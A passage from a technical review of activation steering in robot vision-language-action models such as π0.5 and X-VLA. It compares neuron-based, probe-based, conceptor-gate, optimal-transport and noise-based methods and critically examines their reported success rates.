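| Intended behaviour | Unsteered | Prompting | Value vectors | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
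| Hold a coffee-filled mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Steering through the neurons worked best with the bowls, where the robot chose glass in 47 of 50 runs, compared with 24 without steering. The improvement with the mug also looks real, since chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. The gap with the banana is less convincing, since chance would produce one that large about one time in four.

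The wine-bottle result is also too large to be chance, so the neurons did affect the grasp, but in the wrong direction. Ambiguous words could be the cause. "Base" can mean the bottom of a bottle, the mount of a robot arm or a military camp, and "bottom" is nearly as ambiguous. A negative strength might have produced the preferred grasp, but Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report trying one.

On the real robot, π0.5 still picked up the mug or the chosen object under every method, so whatever steering strength was used did not stop it from grasping. The experiments did not test whether the robot could finish the blender and oven tasks.

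### Was the baseline a fair test?

Buurmeijer and colleagues do not say which words they searched for, how many neurons they used, which layers those neurons were in, or how strongly they activated them. A poor choice of any of these could explain the failure to lift objects higher.

It is unclear whether they overwrote activations. They describe Häon and colleagues' method as an overwrite in one place and as extracting steering vectors from the feed-forward layers in another. Adding a value vector to the residual stream is similar to raising the neuron's activation, but unlike an overwrite, it still lets the activation vary with the input.

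They were also testing neuron steering as a baseline against their own method. Researchers usually put more work into their own method than into baselines, even when they try to be fair. They did tune one baseline, a filter that clips the robot's commanded motion, by giving it a 4 cm safety margin for the 20 cm limit, but they don't mention any similar tuning for the neurons.

This makes the successes more informative than the failures. A careless implementation could easily have kept the robot from ever lifting anything by 20 cm, but it is unlikely to have made the robot start choosing the glass bowl almost every time.

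It is less certain that the robot favored the glass bowl because of what the neurons represent. The unsteered robot chose each bowl about half the time, so any disturbance might easily have shifted its choice. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not include random neurons as a control. They could also have activated neurons for "plastic" to see whether the robot's preference reversed.

### Probe-based steering

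Their own method starts from behaviour instead of words. They pick a measurable feature, such as the height of a lift or whether the robot holds a mug by its handle. For a given backbone layer, they average the residual vectors of all the tokens into one vector x, and train a linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate the feature from it:

ξ̂ = W·x + b

Here ξ̂ is the predicted value, W is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. For yes-or-no features, the probe is a classifier. The experimenter then sets a target interval from ξ_min to ξ_max, and the method finds the smallest shift u that brings the prediction into it:

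minimise ‖u‖² subject to ξ_min ≤ W·(x + u) + b ≤ ξ_max

The shift changes the prediction by W·u, so any part of u perpendicular to W is wasted. The shortest solution points along W:

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂)·W / ‖W‖² if ξ̂ is above ξ_max

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂)·W / ‖W‖² if ξ̂ is below ξ_min

u = 0 otherwise

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with W = (0.3, 0.4), and the probe predicted a lift of 0.15 m when the maximum was 0.10 m. The prediction has to fall by 0.05 m. Since ‖W‖² is 0.25, the shift is (−0.05 / 0.25)W = −0.2W, or (−0.06, −0.08). The dot product of W and this shift is −0.018 − 0.032 = −0.05, which matches the required change.

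The method adds u to every token. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest edit, measured by the sum of squares over all tokens, that moves the average by u. With N tokens, that sum is N·‖u‖². Getting the same shift by editing a single token would make it N²·‖u‖².

Unlike a fixed overwrite, this method does nothing when the prediction is already in the interval. It also handles variation between inputs better than adding a constant vector, which moves every prediction by the same amount and so can bring their average into the interval but leave many of them outside. At layer 9 of π0.5, the adaptive shift put all the predictions inside the interval, which follows from the formula.

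The calculation added about 1 percent to inference time. Sampling several action chunks and picking the best added 16 percent with five samples and 583 percent with 100.

### From predictions to behaviour

Probe-based steering outperformed neuron steering in all four grasping and object-choice tests. It also did well on both height limits, but so did clipping the commanded motion. Steering is more useful for preferences that are hard to write as a limit on each movement, such as holding a mug by its handle.

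The guarantee covers only the probe's prediction, and in about a quarter of runs the robot still held the bottle or the mug the wrong way. One reason may be that the probe learned a correlation. If the robot usually takes the handle when the mug is on its left, a direction that predicts a handle grasp may partly encode the mug's position, and shifting along it may not change the grasp. Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that whether a feature can be predicted is independent of whether it can be controlled. They also point out that timing matters, since the model may not have settled on a grasp early in a run, and later steering cannot undo a grasp that has already happened.

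In the object tests, the robot chose correctly in all 50 runs of each task, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The researchers stress that the method does not guarantee safety.

The comparison with the neurons is uneven because the probe had more information. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained it on 50 unsteered runs, while Häon and colleagues' neuron method uses no robot data. The probe doesn't seem to need many good examples, since for the mug only 7 of the 50 runs showed the preferred grasp. But a laboratory that has no labelled runs, or wants a behaviour its robot never shows, cannot train a probe this way.

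Both methods shift the residual stream at the image and instruction tokens and depend on the action expert to respond. The success of the probes therefore shows that editing the backbone can steer a flow-matching model. Where the neurons failed, the problem was probably the direction or strength of the shift rather than the connection between the backbone and the action expert.

Depth may be part of the reason. If the baseline used neurons as late in the backbone as most of Häon and colleagues' neurons were, it had much less opportunity to affect the expert than a shift after layer 9 has.

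A probe could also help with choosing neurons. Overwriting a cluster S at every token changes the probe's prediction at that layer by

Δξ̂ = Σ (α − ā_i)·(W·v_i), summed over the neurons i in S

where ā_i is the neuron's usual activation averaged over the tokens. The number W·v_i measures how strongly a neuron pushes towards a behaviour, much as Geva and colleagues' static score measures how strongly it pushes towards a word. Comparing the two would show whether "high" neurons push towards high lifts before anyone runs the robot. The formula follows directly from the definitions of the overwrite and the probe, but nobody seems to have used it this way.

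### The same edit in π0 and π0-FAST

The most direct comparison between the two ways of producing actions comes from another experiment by Buurmeijer and colleagues. They took LIBERO versions of π0 and π0-FAST and trained probes for the actions, including Δz, the commanded vertical movement. They then shifted one backbone layer at a time along the probe's direction:

x ← x + α·W

The experiments varied the layer and the strength α, and measured the average change in the model's output over 50 LIBERO episodes. In both models, a higher α generally produced a larger change in Δz. The other five continuous action dimensions behaved similarly, and so did π0.5. The gripper command responded less regularly but still tended to follow α.

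This is good evidence that steering through the backbone does not depend on action tokens, because the same kind of edit changed the vertical command in both π0 and π0-FAST, which come from the same family. It is weaker evidence about steering through neurons, because the directions came from probes trained on robot actions, and a word-based value vector may point in a different direction. The experiment also measured only the model's immediate output, not how steering would change the motion over a whole task.

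Shifting by α·W may exaggerate how much the effect of an edit weakens in later layers. If every number in the residual stream were ten times larger in a later layer, a probe there would need weights ten times smaller to make the same predictions. The shift α·W would then also be ten times smaller, which makes it 100 times smaller relative to the stream. Choosing α so that the probe's prediction changes by the same amount in every layer would give a fairer comparison.

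Shifting only the last layer's output would be a useful check, since it could change π0-FAST's actions but not π0's.

### Does the design affect what the backbone encodes?

In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Buurmeijer and colleagues described action-relevant features as "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable from π0.5, which suggested that flow-matching models might be easier to steer. They dropped this contrast in the revision and instead report that probes can recover useful information from both kinds of model, and that results for actions differ more between simulated and real data than between model designs.

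The revision is more convincing, partly because the test of OpenVLA was harder. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested OpenVLA only on BridgeData V2, which consists of real recordings, using one image and no measurements of the arm's position. OpenVLA's probes also predicted single actions, while the other models' probes predicted an average over a whole chunk of actions, which smooths out some of the noise. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 are easier to compare with each other because all three were tested on both LIBERO and DROID.

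The probes identified the gripper's state almost perfectly and recovered the hand's orientation with R² between 0.53 and 0.99. π0.5 had the best average score for continuous features on both datasets, but not for the gripper. Scores for actions were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO, while scores for the robot's state hardly differed.

Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that models trained on LIBERO learn a fairly rigid link between state and action, whereas varied human demonstrations leave several actions possible in a given state. Human demonstrations are also noisier, which lowers the best score any probe could reach. If the first explanation is right, steering may be easier in simulation than on real robots, because the rigid link gives the probe a clearer direction for steering. But the real-robot tests went well, perhaps because they involved grasps and object choices instead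 of exact movements.

### The test on X-VLA

Babu and colleagues ran their height experiment on X-VLA as well, using LIBERO-Goal, to see whether their method worked on another architecture. X-VLA is a flow-matching model with about 0.9 billion parameters. These are their results:

| Condition | Mean height (m) | 95th percentile of height (m) | Area above threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
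| Unsteered | 1.041 | 1.140 | 161.6 | 59% |
| Fixed strength 20 | 1.020 | 1.073 | 626.7 | 25% |
| PID controller | 1.046 | 1.087 | 183.4 | 60% |
| Learned controller | 1.037 | 1.123 | 400.3 | 60% |

The fixed overwrite more than halved the success rate and lowered the arm. Mean height fell by 2 cm and the 95th percentile by almost 7 cm. The area above threshold nearly quadrupled, but this measure grows with episode length, so slower runs probably explain the increase.

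Babu and colleagues write that their controllers improved the height measures while preserving success. The area above threshold rose, but the PID controller raised the mean height by only 5 mm, the learned controller lowered it slightly, and both lowered the 95th percentile height. As on LIBERO with OpenVLA, there is little sign that the controllers made the arm work higher.

The unsteered success rate is also suspiciously low. In *X-VLA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report 97.8 percent on the same suite, and 96.0 percent when they tuned only about 1 percent of the parameters. Something in the later set-up must have differed. X-VLA outputs hand positions, whereas OpenVLA outputs changes in position, so code written for OpenVLA needs adapting. X-VLA also has a separate set of learned input vectors for each robot set-up, and choosing the wrong set would lower its success rate.

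Another possible source of error is the Hugging Face download page for the LIBERO version, *X-VLA 0.9B (Libero Edition)* (2toINF, 2025). Its example code loads a version for a different robot, the WidowX. Anyone who copied the code unchanged would run the wrong model, although that model would probably score well below 59 percent. Whatever the cause, the overwrite may have damaged a poorly functioning X-VLA more than it would damage a properly configured one.

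### Which part of X-VLA did they edit?

Babu and colleagues do not say which layers of X-VLA they overwrote. The layers could be in the vision-language encoder from Microsoft's Florence-2, which processes the main image and the instruction, or in the separate 24-layer transformer that then produces the actions. The encoder corresponds to the backbone in π0 and the transformer to the action expert. However, Zheng and colleagues call the action transformer a backbone, while 2toINF uses that word for the encoder.

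The method for choosing neurons doesn't settle the question either. It needs a vocabulary head, and X-VLA has none. The released code, *X-VLA-WidowX / modeling_xvla.py* (2toINF, 2025), deletes Florence-2's vocabulary head and its text-writing decoder. Babu and colleagues could have used the head from the original Florence-2, or the table of word vectors that X-VLA keeps for processing instructions. But the original head was built for the decoder's output, not the encoder's, so word lists for encoder neurons would be doubtful even before robot training. The lists would mean very little for neurons in the action transformer, which never learned to produce words.

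If they did edit the encoder, the change reached the actions by a different route from the one in π0. The encoder runs once per chunk, and the action transformer receives only its final output, so an edit in any encoder layer, including the last, can reach the actions. The transformer uses this output in each of ten denoising steps. In the released code, it predicts the finished actions at every step and the robot executes the final prediction, so an edit to the encoder would still be present in the input to that prediction.

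But X-VLA's action transformer would also receive some unedited information about the scene, because images from the wrist camera skip the language part of the encoder, where the neurons would be overwritten. In π0, all the images pass through the edited backbone. The wrist images could therefore help X-VLA correct a misleading signal from the encoder, which might weaken steering.

If they edited the action transformer instead, the overwrite could act directly on the noisy actions at every denoising step. The drop in success would then be evidence about the action transformer, and very little evidence about backbone neurons.

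## What happens when the action expert is steered directly?

In 2026 several research groups edited the activations of action experts, and most report that the robot's behaviour changed as intended. The edits slowed simulated arms, reduced vertical movement and raised success rates. The groups used recordings of robots at work to decide what to edit. They couldn't choose neurons by the words associated with them, because the expert has no vocabulary head to project neurons onto. Other methods steer the expert without editing its activations, either by choosing the random noise it starts from or by adjusting its velocities.

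### Why word lists fail in the expert

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists the properties of text models that interpretability tools rely on, including a single residual stream, a single output matrix, layers that are all alike, one forward pass per output and a target token to check a prediction against. The guide gives seven cautions about such properties, and between two and six of them apply to a given VLA, depending on its design.

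π0 keeps few of these properties. The expert's 18 layers do have the same structure. But its residual stream is separate from the backbone's, it runs ten times per chunk, and its last matrix turns each action token's vector into 32 numbers instead of word scores. There is no correct token to compare the result with.

Researchers could still score an expert neuron through that last matrix, but the scores would be hard to interpret because they would describe the denoising velocity, not the speed of the robot's hand. For an action of 0.4, noise of −1.0 gives a velocity of 1.4 and noise of 1.8 gives −1.4, but the robot does the same thing in both cases. A neuron that raises the velocity therefore doesn't stand for "up" or "fast" the way a backbone neuron can stand for a word.

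Researchers have instead taken labels from the robot's behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* links features to clusters of key moments in the hand's movement. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's expert to read the action's direction and the gripper's state, and used them to predict whether the robot would fail.

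### How COAST builds its gate

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, by Miao, Kim and colleagues, is based on the hypothesis that the backbone's states contain most of what a task requires and that the expert does not use all of it.

The robot first attempts a task 15 times. For each attempt, Miao and colleagues record the expert's residual stream after a chosen layer at every denoising step. They average over the action tokens to get one 1,024-dimensional vector per step, then group the vectors by whether the attempt succeeded. They also record the activations of the expert's neurons, but edit only the residual stream.

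For each group, they subtract the average vector and compute the covariance matrix R, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. From R they compute a conceptor, a matrix that works as a soft filter:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The setting α is the conceptor's aperture and has nothing to do with the strength α of a fixed overwrite. Along a direction in which the vectors have variance λ, the conceptor multiplies by

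μ = λ / (λ + α⁻²)

This is close to 1 if the variance is large and close to 0 if it is small.

The next step combines the success conceptor C_s and the failure conceptor C_f into a filter for "success and not failure":

C_steer = (C_s⁻¹ + (I − C_f)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A direction passes through this filter only if it varies a lot in successes and little in failures. While the robot works, COAST multiplies the residual vector h of every action token by a gate:

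h ← M·h, with M = (1 − β)I + β·C_steer

The strength β lies between 0 and 1, and the best settings mostly used 0.1 or 0.3. A single gate applies the same multiplication at all ten denoising steps.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3, and both conceptors share the same directions. The gate then treats three directions as follows:

| Variance in successes | Variance in failures | C_s | C_f | C_steer | Gate multiplies by |
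|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The gate shrinks every direction, but shrinks the success-related ones least. Miao and colleagues estimate that C_steer retains only about 1 percent of the expert's 1,024 dimensions, so the gate reduces nearly the whole vector by about the fraction β. The next layer's normalisation cancels a uniform reduction, but the residual stream itself stays smaller, so the updates that later layers add are larger relative to it than usual.

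The method also doesn't account for any difference between the averages of the two groups. If successes and failures had the same spread in every direction around different averages, the two conceptors would be identical. Yet the gate multiplies the whole vector, including the average that the fitting removed.

### What COAST did to success rates

Miao and colleagues tested COAST on two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and on Diffusion Policy, a denoising robot model that is not a VLA. GR00T N1.5 takes four denoising steps. They used the simulated benchmarks LIBERO-Long, MetaWorld (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks).

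They compared COAST with three alternatives. Additive steering adds a multiple of the difference between the average success and failure activations. SAE steering does the same with a direction that a sparse autoencoder has helped to select. Fine-tuning trains the model further on its own successful attempts. These are the average success rates in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | Additive | SAE | COAST, one gate | COAST, gate per step |
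|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69 | 53 | 79 | 77 | 94 | 94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43 | 40 | 47 | 60 | 76 | 80 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 31 | 42 | 49 | 55 | 55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 50 | 62 | 69 | 75 | 71 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | – | 36 | 42 | 45 | 46 |

Applying the gate in the backbone of π0-FAST, which has no action expert, raised success from 57 to 70 percent on MetaWorld and from 62 to 84 percent on nine LIBERO-Long tasks.

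The largest gains come from models that were not fully trained. A fully trained π0.5 almost never fails on LIBERO, which leaves too few failures to learn from, so Miao and colleagues used a version from step 2,000 of a 30,000-step training run. For MetaWorld they used step 5,000. More training may therefore have produced much of the same improvement. The RoboCasa models were fully trained, and one gate for all steps added 13 to 16 percentage points.

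Fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it learned only from successful attempts, and the early π0.5 succeeded in just one of 15 attempts at placing two mugs on plates. Miao and colleagues also report the amount of data inconsistently, giving 15 attempts per task in one place and 30 in another.

On a real DROID robot, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials each. The model had no extra training on those tasks, so the objection about unfinished models applies less to this result.

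### How much of the gain is luck?

Miao and colleagues report that they chose the settings on the 15 fitting attempts and then measured success on 30 new ones. The published numbers don't fit this description well. All 30 steered success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO-Long are multiples of 1/15. With 30 attempts per task, about half should be values such as 0.50 or 0.77, which 15 attempts cannot produce. The unsteered rates also match those from the 15 fitting attempts on each task.

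According to one caption, each MetaWorld result is the best from a sweep of nine settings. If the same attempts were used both to choose the setting and to measure its success rate, the results are too high. For example, if a gate had no effect on a task where the robot succeeds 57 percent of the time, the best of nine settings, with 15 attempts each, would still show a success rate of about 75 percent on average.

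Luck in picking the best setting probably doesn't explain all of COAST's improvement on LIBERO-Long. Each version of COAST had 30 settings. Picking the best of 30 useless gates could raise the success rate from 43 percent to roughly two thirds, but the reported rates are 76 and 80 percent. However, additive steering had only four settings, so the comparison between the two methods favours COAST.

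Miao and colleagues also built random gates, which shrink the residual stream by the same amounts but in random directions. Over 26 MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 succeeded 55 percent of the time with random gates, compared with 58 percent unsteered and 80 percent with COAST. This suggests that the choice of directions matters.

Random gates raised the success rate on some tasks and lowered it on others. On the ten tasks that Miao and colleagues list, the average rate was 36 percent without steering, 61 percent with random gates and 79 percent with COAST. Subtracting these tasks from the overall results implies that random gates lowered the average on the other 16 from about 72 to 51 percent. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a task that happened to go badly in its first 15 attempts tends to go better in the next 15, whatever the gate does.

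Their evidence that a gate fitted on one task also helps on others is harder to use. The unsteered robot put the cheese and butter in the basket 60 percent of the time, so the reported gain of 80 percentage points with a gate from another task would put its success rate at an impossible 140 percent.

### One gate for all steps or a separate gate for each

The expert's input changes from pure noise to a nearly finished action over the ten steps, so the directions that separate success from failure could change too. Miao and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate gate for each step, using only that step's activations.

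Using separate gates instead of one made little difference. In the five comparisons above, separate gates ranged from 4 points better to 4 points worse. Across all 26 steered MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 reached 81 percent with one gate and 82 percent with separate gates. The 4-point advantage on LIBERO-Long is smaller than its standard error, which is about 5 points if each version made 150 attempts.

GR00T N1.5 did worse with separate gates in RoboCasa, which Miao and colleagues count among the longer tasks. They still conclude that separate gates help on longer tasks, and take this as a sign that the relevant directions shift during denoising.

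The similar results are slightly surprising because a single gate mixes activations from all ten denoising steps. Activations vary a lot along any direction that tracks denoising progress, in both successes and failures, so the combined filter suppresses that direction, as in the second row of the worked example. This does little harm, possibly because π0.5's expert receives the denoising time again in every layer, through its normalisation.

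It is also unclear what "per step" means in RoboCasa. The best settings for π0.5 each list a single step, the first for six tasks and the last for one. This could mean that the gate acted only at that step, in which case editing one step worked as well as editing all ten. That would be unexpected for precise movements, since later steps remove most of an early edit when the observation nearly determines the action. It could also mean that the gate from that step was used at all the others.

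### Changing speed and vertical movement

COAST can't show whether an edit to the expert controls a particular kind of motion, because its only target is success. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, tested this with π0.5 and SmolVLA on LIBERO. They measured speed from the change in the hand's position in each predicted action:

speed = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

To slow the arm, Khayatan and colleagues collect the expert's activations during its fastest and slowest actions. They then compute an optimal transport map T, which pairs the fast activations with slow ones so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. During a run, a linear classifier checks whether the current activation h looks fast. If it does, the method finds the most similar recorded fast activation P(h), looks up its slow partner and mixes that into h:

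h ← (1 − α)·h + α·T(P(h))

Here α is again a strength, usually 0.5. Because the method mixes in activations the expert produced itself, it may keep the expert closer to its usual states than a fixed overwrite would. At full strength, the method still caused failures.

The method could speed up or slow down the arm in both models, usually with little loss of success. On LIBERO-Long it slowed the arm significantly, while the success rate fell from 96 to 90 percent. A map learned on some tasks also worked on others in the same suite, though the effect was weaker in LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ most.

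Vertical movement was harder to control. Khayatan and colleagues could change it in π0.5 but not in SmolVLA, and success fell. In LIBERO-Object, an arm that moved less vertically could not lift objects into the basket. Their measure adds upward and downward movement together, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean the arm worked at a lower height.

Decreases were again more reliable than increases, as with the "slow" and "low" neurons in 2025. Mixing activations might favour decreases by itself. If the expert responds to a mixture by averaging two movements in different directions, the result can be shorter than either. For example, two 2 cm steps at right angles average to a 1.4 cm step. Averaging can't fully explain the results, since the method also made the arm faster.

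### Does adding a fixed direction work in the expert?

In SmolVLA's action expert, Khayatan and colleagues could decode speed with a linear classifier but could not reliably change it by shifting activations along a fixed direction. The classifier distinguished activations for fast and slow movements with almost 100 percent accuracy at late denoising steps, compared with at most 87 percent in the backbone.

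The high accuracy at late steps is not very informative, because by then the noisy action is almost the finished one, whose speed defines the labels. The accuracy above 93 percent in the deeper layers at the first step is better evidence, because the action is still noise at that point. The backbone's accuracy comes from the last token only, and it might have been higher at other tokens.

They also show that the fast and slow activations form clouds of different shapes, so no fixed shift can turn one into the other. This is weaker evidence than the failed steering runs, because a shift doesn't have to reproduce the slow cloud's shape to slow the arm. The failed runs conflict with Buurmeijer and colleagues' success with linear probes in π0.5's backbone, but the two groups steered different features with different targets, which could explain the disagreement.

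A fixed direction can work in the expert when the aim is success. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, trained a linear classifier to tell activations in failed attempts from those in successful ones, using up to ten attempts of each kind. They then shift the residual vector r of one action token per layer along the classifier's weights w:

r ← r ± α·(‖r‖ / ‖w‖)·w

Dividing by ‖w‖ and multiplying by ‖r‖ makes the length of the shift a fixed fraction α of the length of r. The tests used values of α between 3 and 20 percent.

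The method raised fully trained π0.5's average success from 44.4 to 66.2 percent on 15 LIBERO tasks with changed scenes or object positions. Lei and colleagues had picked tasks that π0.5 completed only some of the time. They chose α from 20 attempts per setting, then ran 150 attempts per task with the best value, so these results depend much less on luck than COAST's.

The sign of the shift is more puzzling. Lei and colleagues had to try both signs, because on some tasks pushing towards "failure" worked better than pushing away from it. They suggest that w represents some quantity that a task can need more or less of. The result could also mean that the direction predicts failure without causing it.

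They steered only at the last denoising step. No later step can undo such an edit, but with ten steps only a tenth of the change in velocity reaches the action. Moving an action value by 0.1 therefore requires changing the last velocity by 1. Last-step edits still helped, which suggests that small corrections to nearly finished actions can determine whether a task succeeds.

### Steering through the noise

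Denoising is deterministic once the model has drawn its starting noise z, so the finished action chunk is a function a = G(s, z) of the observation s and the noise. A small network can therefore learn to choose z while the VLA stays unchanged. DSRL, an earlier method by Wagenmaker and colleagues, trains this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the robot succeeds.

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, added human corrections. A person who takes over the robot provides an action, not a noise vector, so the method has to run denoising backwards. The Euler update turns x into y = x + δ·v(x), which means that x has to satisfy

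x = y − δ·v(x)

The method starts with the guess x = y, puts it into the right-hand side and repeats this with each result. For example, if δ = 0.1, v(x) = 1 − 2x and y = 0.6, the first four guesses are 0.6, 0.62, 0.624 and 0.6248, which approach the exact answer of 0.625. The guesses converge if δ times the steepest slope of v is below 1. Repeating this for every denoising step recovers the noise that would have produced the person's action, and the small network learns to output that noise.

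Lu and colleagues tested this on a real arm, using a policy with π0's design on four tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a towel. After an average of 66 minutes of training, success rose from 20 to 90 percent, with 20 trials per task. DSRL reached 55 percent, and DAgger, which trains the policy directly on human corrections, reached 60 percent. The comparison with DSRL is not quite even because DSRL received no human help.

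Lu and colleagues prove that every action has a matching noise vector if the velocity changes smoothly enough, but that vector may be very unusual. In the one-dimensional model with s = 0.1, moving the action by 0.5 takes a noise value five standard deviations from the mean, which would almost never have occurred in the expert's training. Noise steering is therefore better suited to choosing among actions the model is already likely to produce than to producing new ones. It also depends on several denoising steps, because with a single step the one-dimensional model gives the same action for any noise.

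The velocity offers another place to intervene. *Zero-Shot VLA Adaptation with Retrieved Guidance* (2026) defines a penalty L that is large when the actions A break a constraint, and subtracts its gradient at each denoising step:

v_guided = v − γ·∇L(A)

The strength γ sets how strongly the constraint influences the actions. Like noise steering, this method leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and requires no knowledge of what the expert's neurons do. But someone has to write the desired behaviour as a formula over actions, which is much easier for a path through space than for an instruction like "carefully".

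## How do the two places of intervention compare?

Editing the backbone can determine which task a flow-matching robot attempts, while the clearest changes in speed have come from editing the action expert. The better place for controlling motion is less clear, because nobody seems to have steered the same property, such as speed, in both networks of one model. The closest evidence comes from Grant and colleagues, who copied activations from one run into another in both networks.

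### Does the instruction affect the robot?

Steering a robot through word-related neurons makes little sense if words don't influence its actions. An early abstract by Grant and colleagues suggested that they don't. It reported that "vision completely dominates language" and that models did about as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The revised paper gives very different results for π0.5:

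| LIBERO suite | Success with the correct instruction | Success with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| Long | 86.4% | 56.6% |

Each figure comes from 500 attempts, but with only one starting layout per task, so a suite covers just ten situations.

All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so the images don't show which task the robot should do. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models rely on language when the images leave the goal unclear. This fits the figures fairly well, but the large drop in LIBERO-Object shows that π0.5 also needs the instruction in other scenes.

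π0.5 does not follow the meaning of its instructions closely. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the name of the object in the instruction had no significant effect on where the hand ended up. But when Grant and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different LIBERO-Goal task, it never completed the original one in 236 attempts. The fine-tuned model may treat an instruction mostly as a label for one of the tasks it has practised.

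A linear probe still distinguished types of instruction from π0.5's backbone states with 99.3 percent accuracy. A direction for "slow" might likewise be easy to read in the backbone but have little effect on the robot.

### Restoring a missing instruction

Grant and colleagues recorded the backbone's activations during successful runs with the correct instruction, then copied them into runs with an empty instruction. Success rose from 6 to 80 percent in LIBERO-Goal and from 22 to 70 percent in LIBERO-Object. The rise from 62 to 78 percent in LIBERO-Spatial could be due to chance. The resulting actions were nearly identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

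They present this as evidence that vision dominates the choice of action. However, the backbone had processed the images together with the correct instruction, so the copied activations contained information from both. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of vision and language, though it shows that the expert can get the information it needs from the backbone.

Another of their experiments isolates the instruction better. They replaced it with filler words of the same length and edited the backbone only at the instruction tokens (in some other models they also had to edit later tokens or the image tokens). To find the edit, they recorded three runs with the true instruction and three with the filler, and averaged the difference between the two sets of residual vectors over all the instruction positions. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction û, which they added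 to each instruction token's vector x:

x ← x + ρ·‖x‖·û

The strength ρ sets the size of the edit as a fraction of the vector's length. These are the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal:

| Edit at the instruction tokens | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Single direction û | 113 of 150 |
| Random direction of the same length | 6 of 150 |
| Edit taken from another task | 2 of 150 |
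| Residual vectors from the true instruction | 137 of 150 |
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 |

Editing one direction in one layer worked for nine of the ten tasks, and the controls rule out a general effect of disturbing the model. This is strong evidence that a small backbone edit can set the goal of a flow-matching model. Edits to the language pathway also restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5. In SmolVLA, though, a single direction never worked, and each instruction token needed a different edit.

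The direction worked in the third layer of PaliGemma and, less well, in the sixth. A pilot in the tenth and fourteenth layers had failed. One reason may be that each of the expert's layers attends to the corresponding layer of PaliGemma, so after an edit to the tenth layer's output, the expert's first ten layers still receive the filler. This is a bad sign for steering with the neurons from 2025, most of which were in layers 15 to 17. But Buurmeijer and colleagues changed π0.5's grasps and object choices by applying a probe-based shift to all the backbone's tokens, so how deep an edit can work may depend on which tokens one edits.

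A robot normally has an instruction already, and the edit should change how it carries that instruction out. The experiment leaves out this situation, which matters most for steering motion. Grant and colleagues gave the robot a goal when it had none, using runs in which it had already completed the task in the same scene. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

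### Sparse autoencoder features

Swann and colleagues also steered π0.5 without an instruction. They used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to change which object a real DROID robot chose. According to Buurmeijer and colleagues, Swann's team tested features in π0.5's residual streams by both adding and removing them.

A feature is more useful for steering if it works beyond the episodes in which it was found. Swann and colleagues judge this by four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later adopted the same statistics. A feature that appears in many episodes is more likely to represent something general, such as grasping, than one that appears in a single episode.

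Swann and colleagues found that knowledge insulation and larger training sets both promote general features. Steering may therefore work better on π0.5 as released than on a copy fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations.

In Grant and colleagues' experiment, SAE features kept most of the goal information. When steered in the sixth layer with a direction built from 32 features, the model completed the chosen task in 64 of 150 attempts, compared with 74 with the original direction.

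### How much do the late backbone layers matter?

Grant and colleagues also replaced one backbone layer's output at a time with an SAE's reconstruction of the average over all tokens. This gave every token the same vector, which removed information about where things were in the image. The robot almost always failed when they edited any of the first 14 layers. When they edited one of the last four, it succeeded in 60 to 85 percent of attempts, compared with 87.5 percent without the edit.

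They suggest that late layers represent the goal and the scene in a form that hardly varies between tokens. A simpler explanation is that late layers have little influence on the expert because few or none of the expert's layers receive their output.

If the robot can do its task with such badly damaged late layers, setting six neurons there may not change much. But the damage left the average over tokens in place, and a fixed overwrite shifts that average, so a "slow" neuron in layer 16 could still affect the motion even if the expert needs little spatial detail from that layer.

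### Replaying activations in the expert

Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's residual stream after the last two layers during one task and copied it into runs of another task at all 50 action tokens. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 runs, π0.5's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the intended task. They interpret this as a motor program tied to positions in the workspace.

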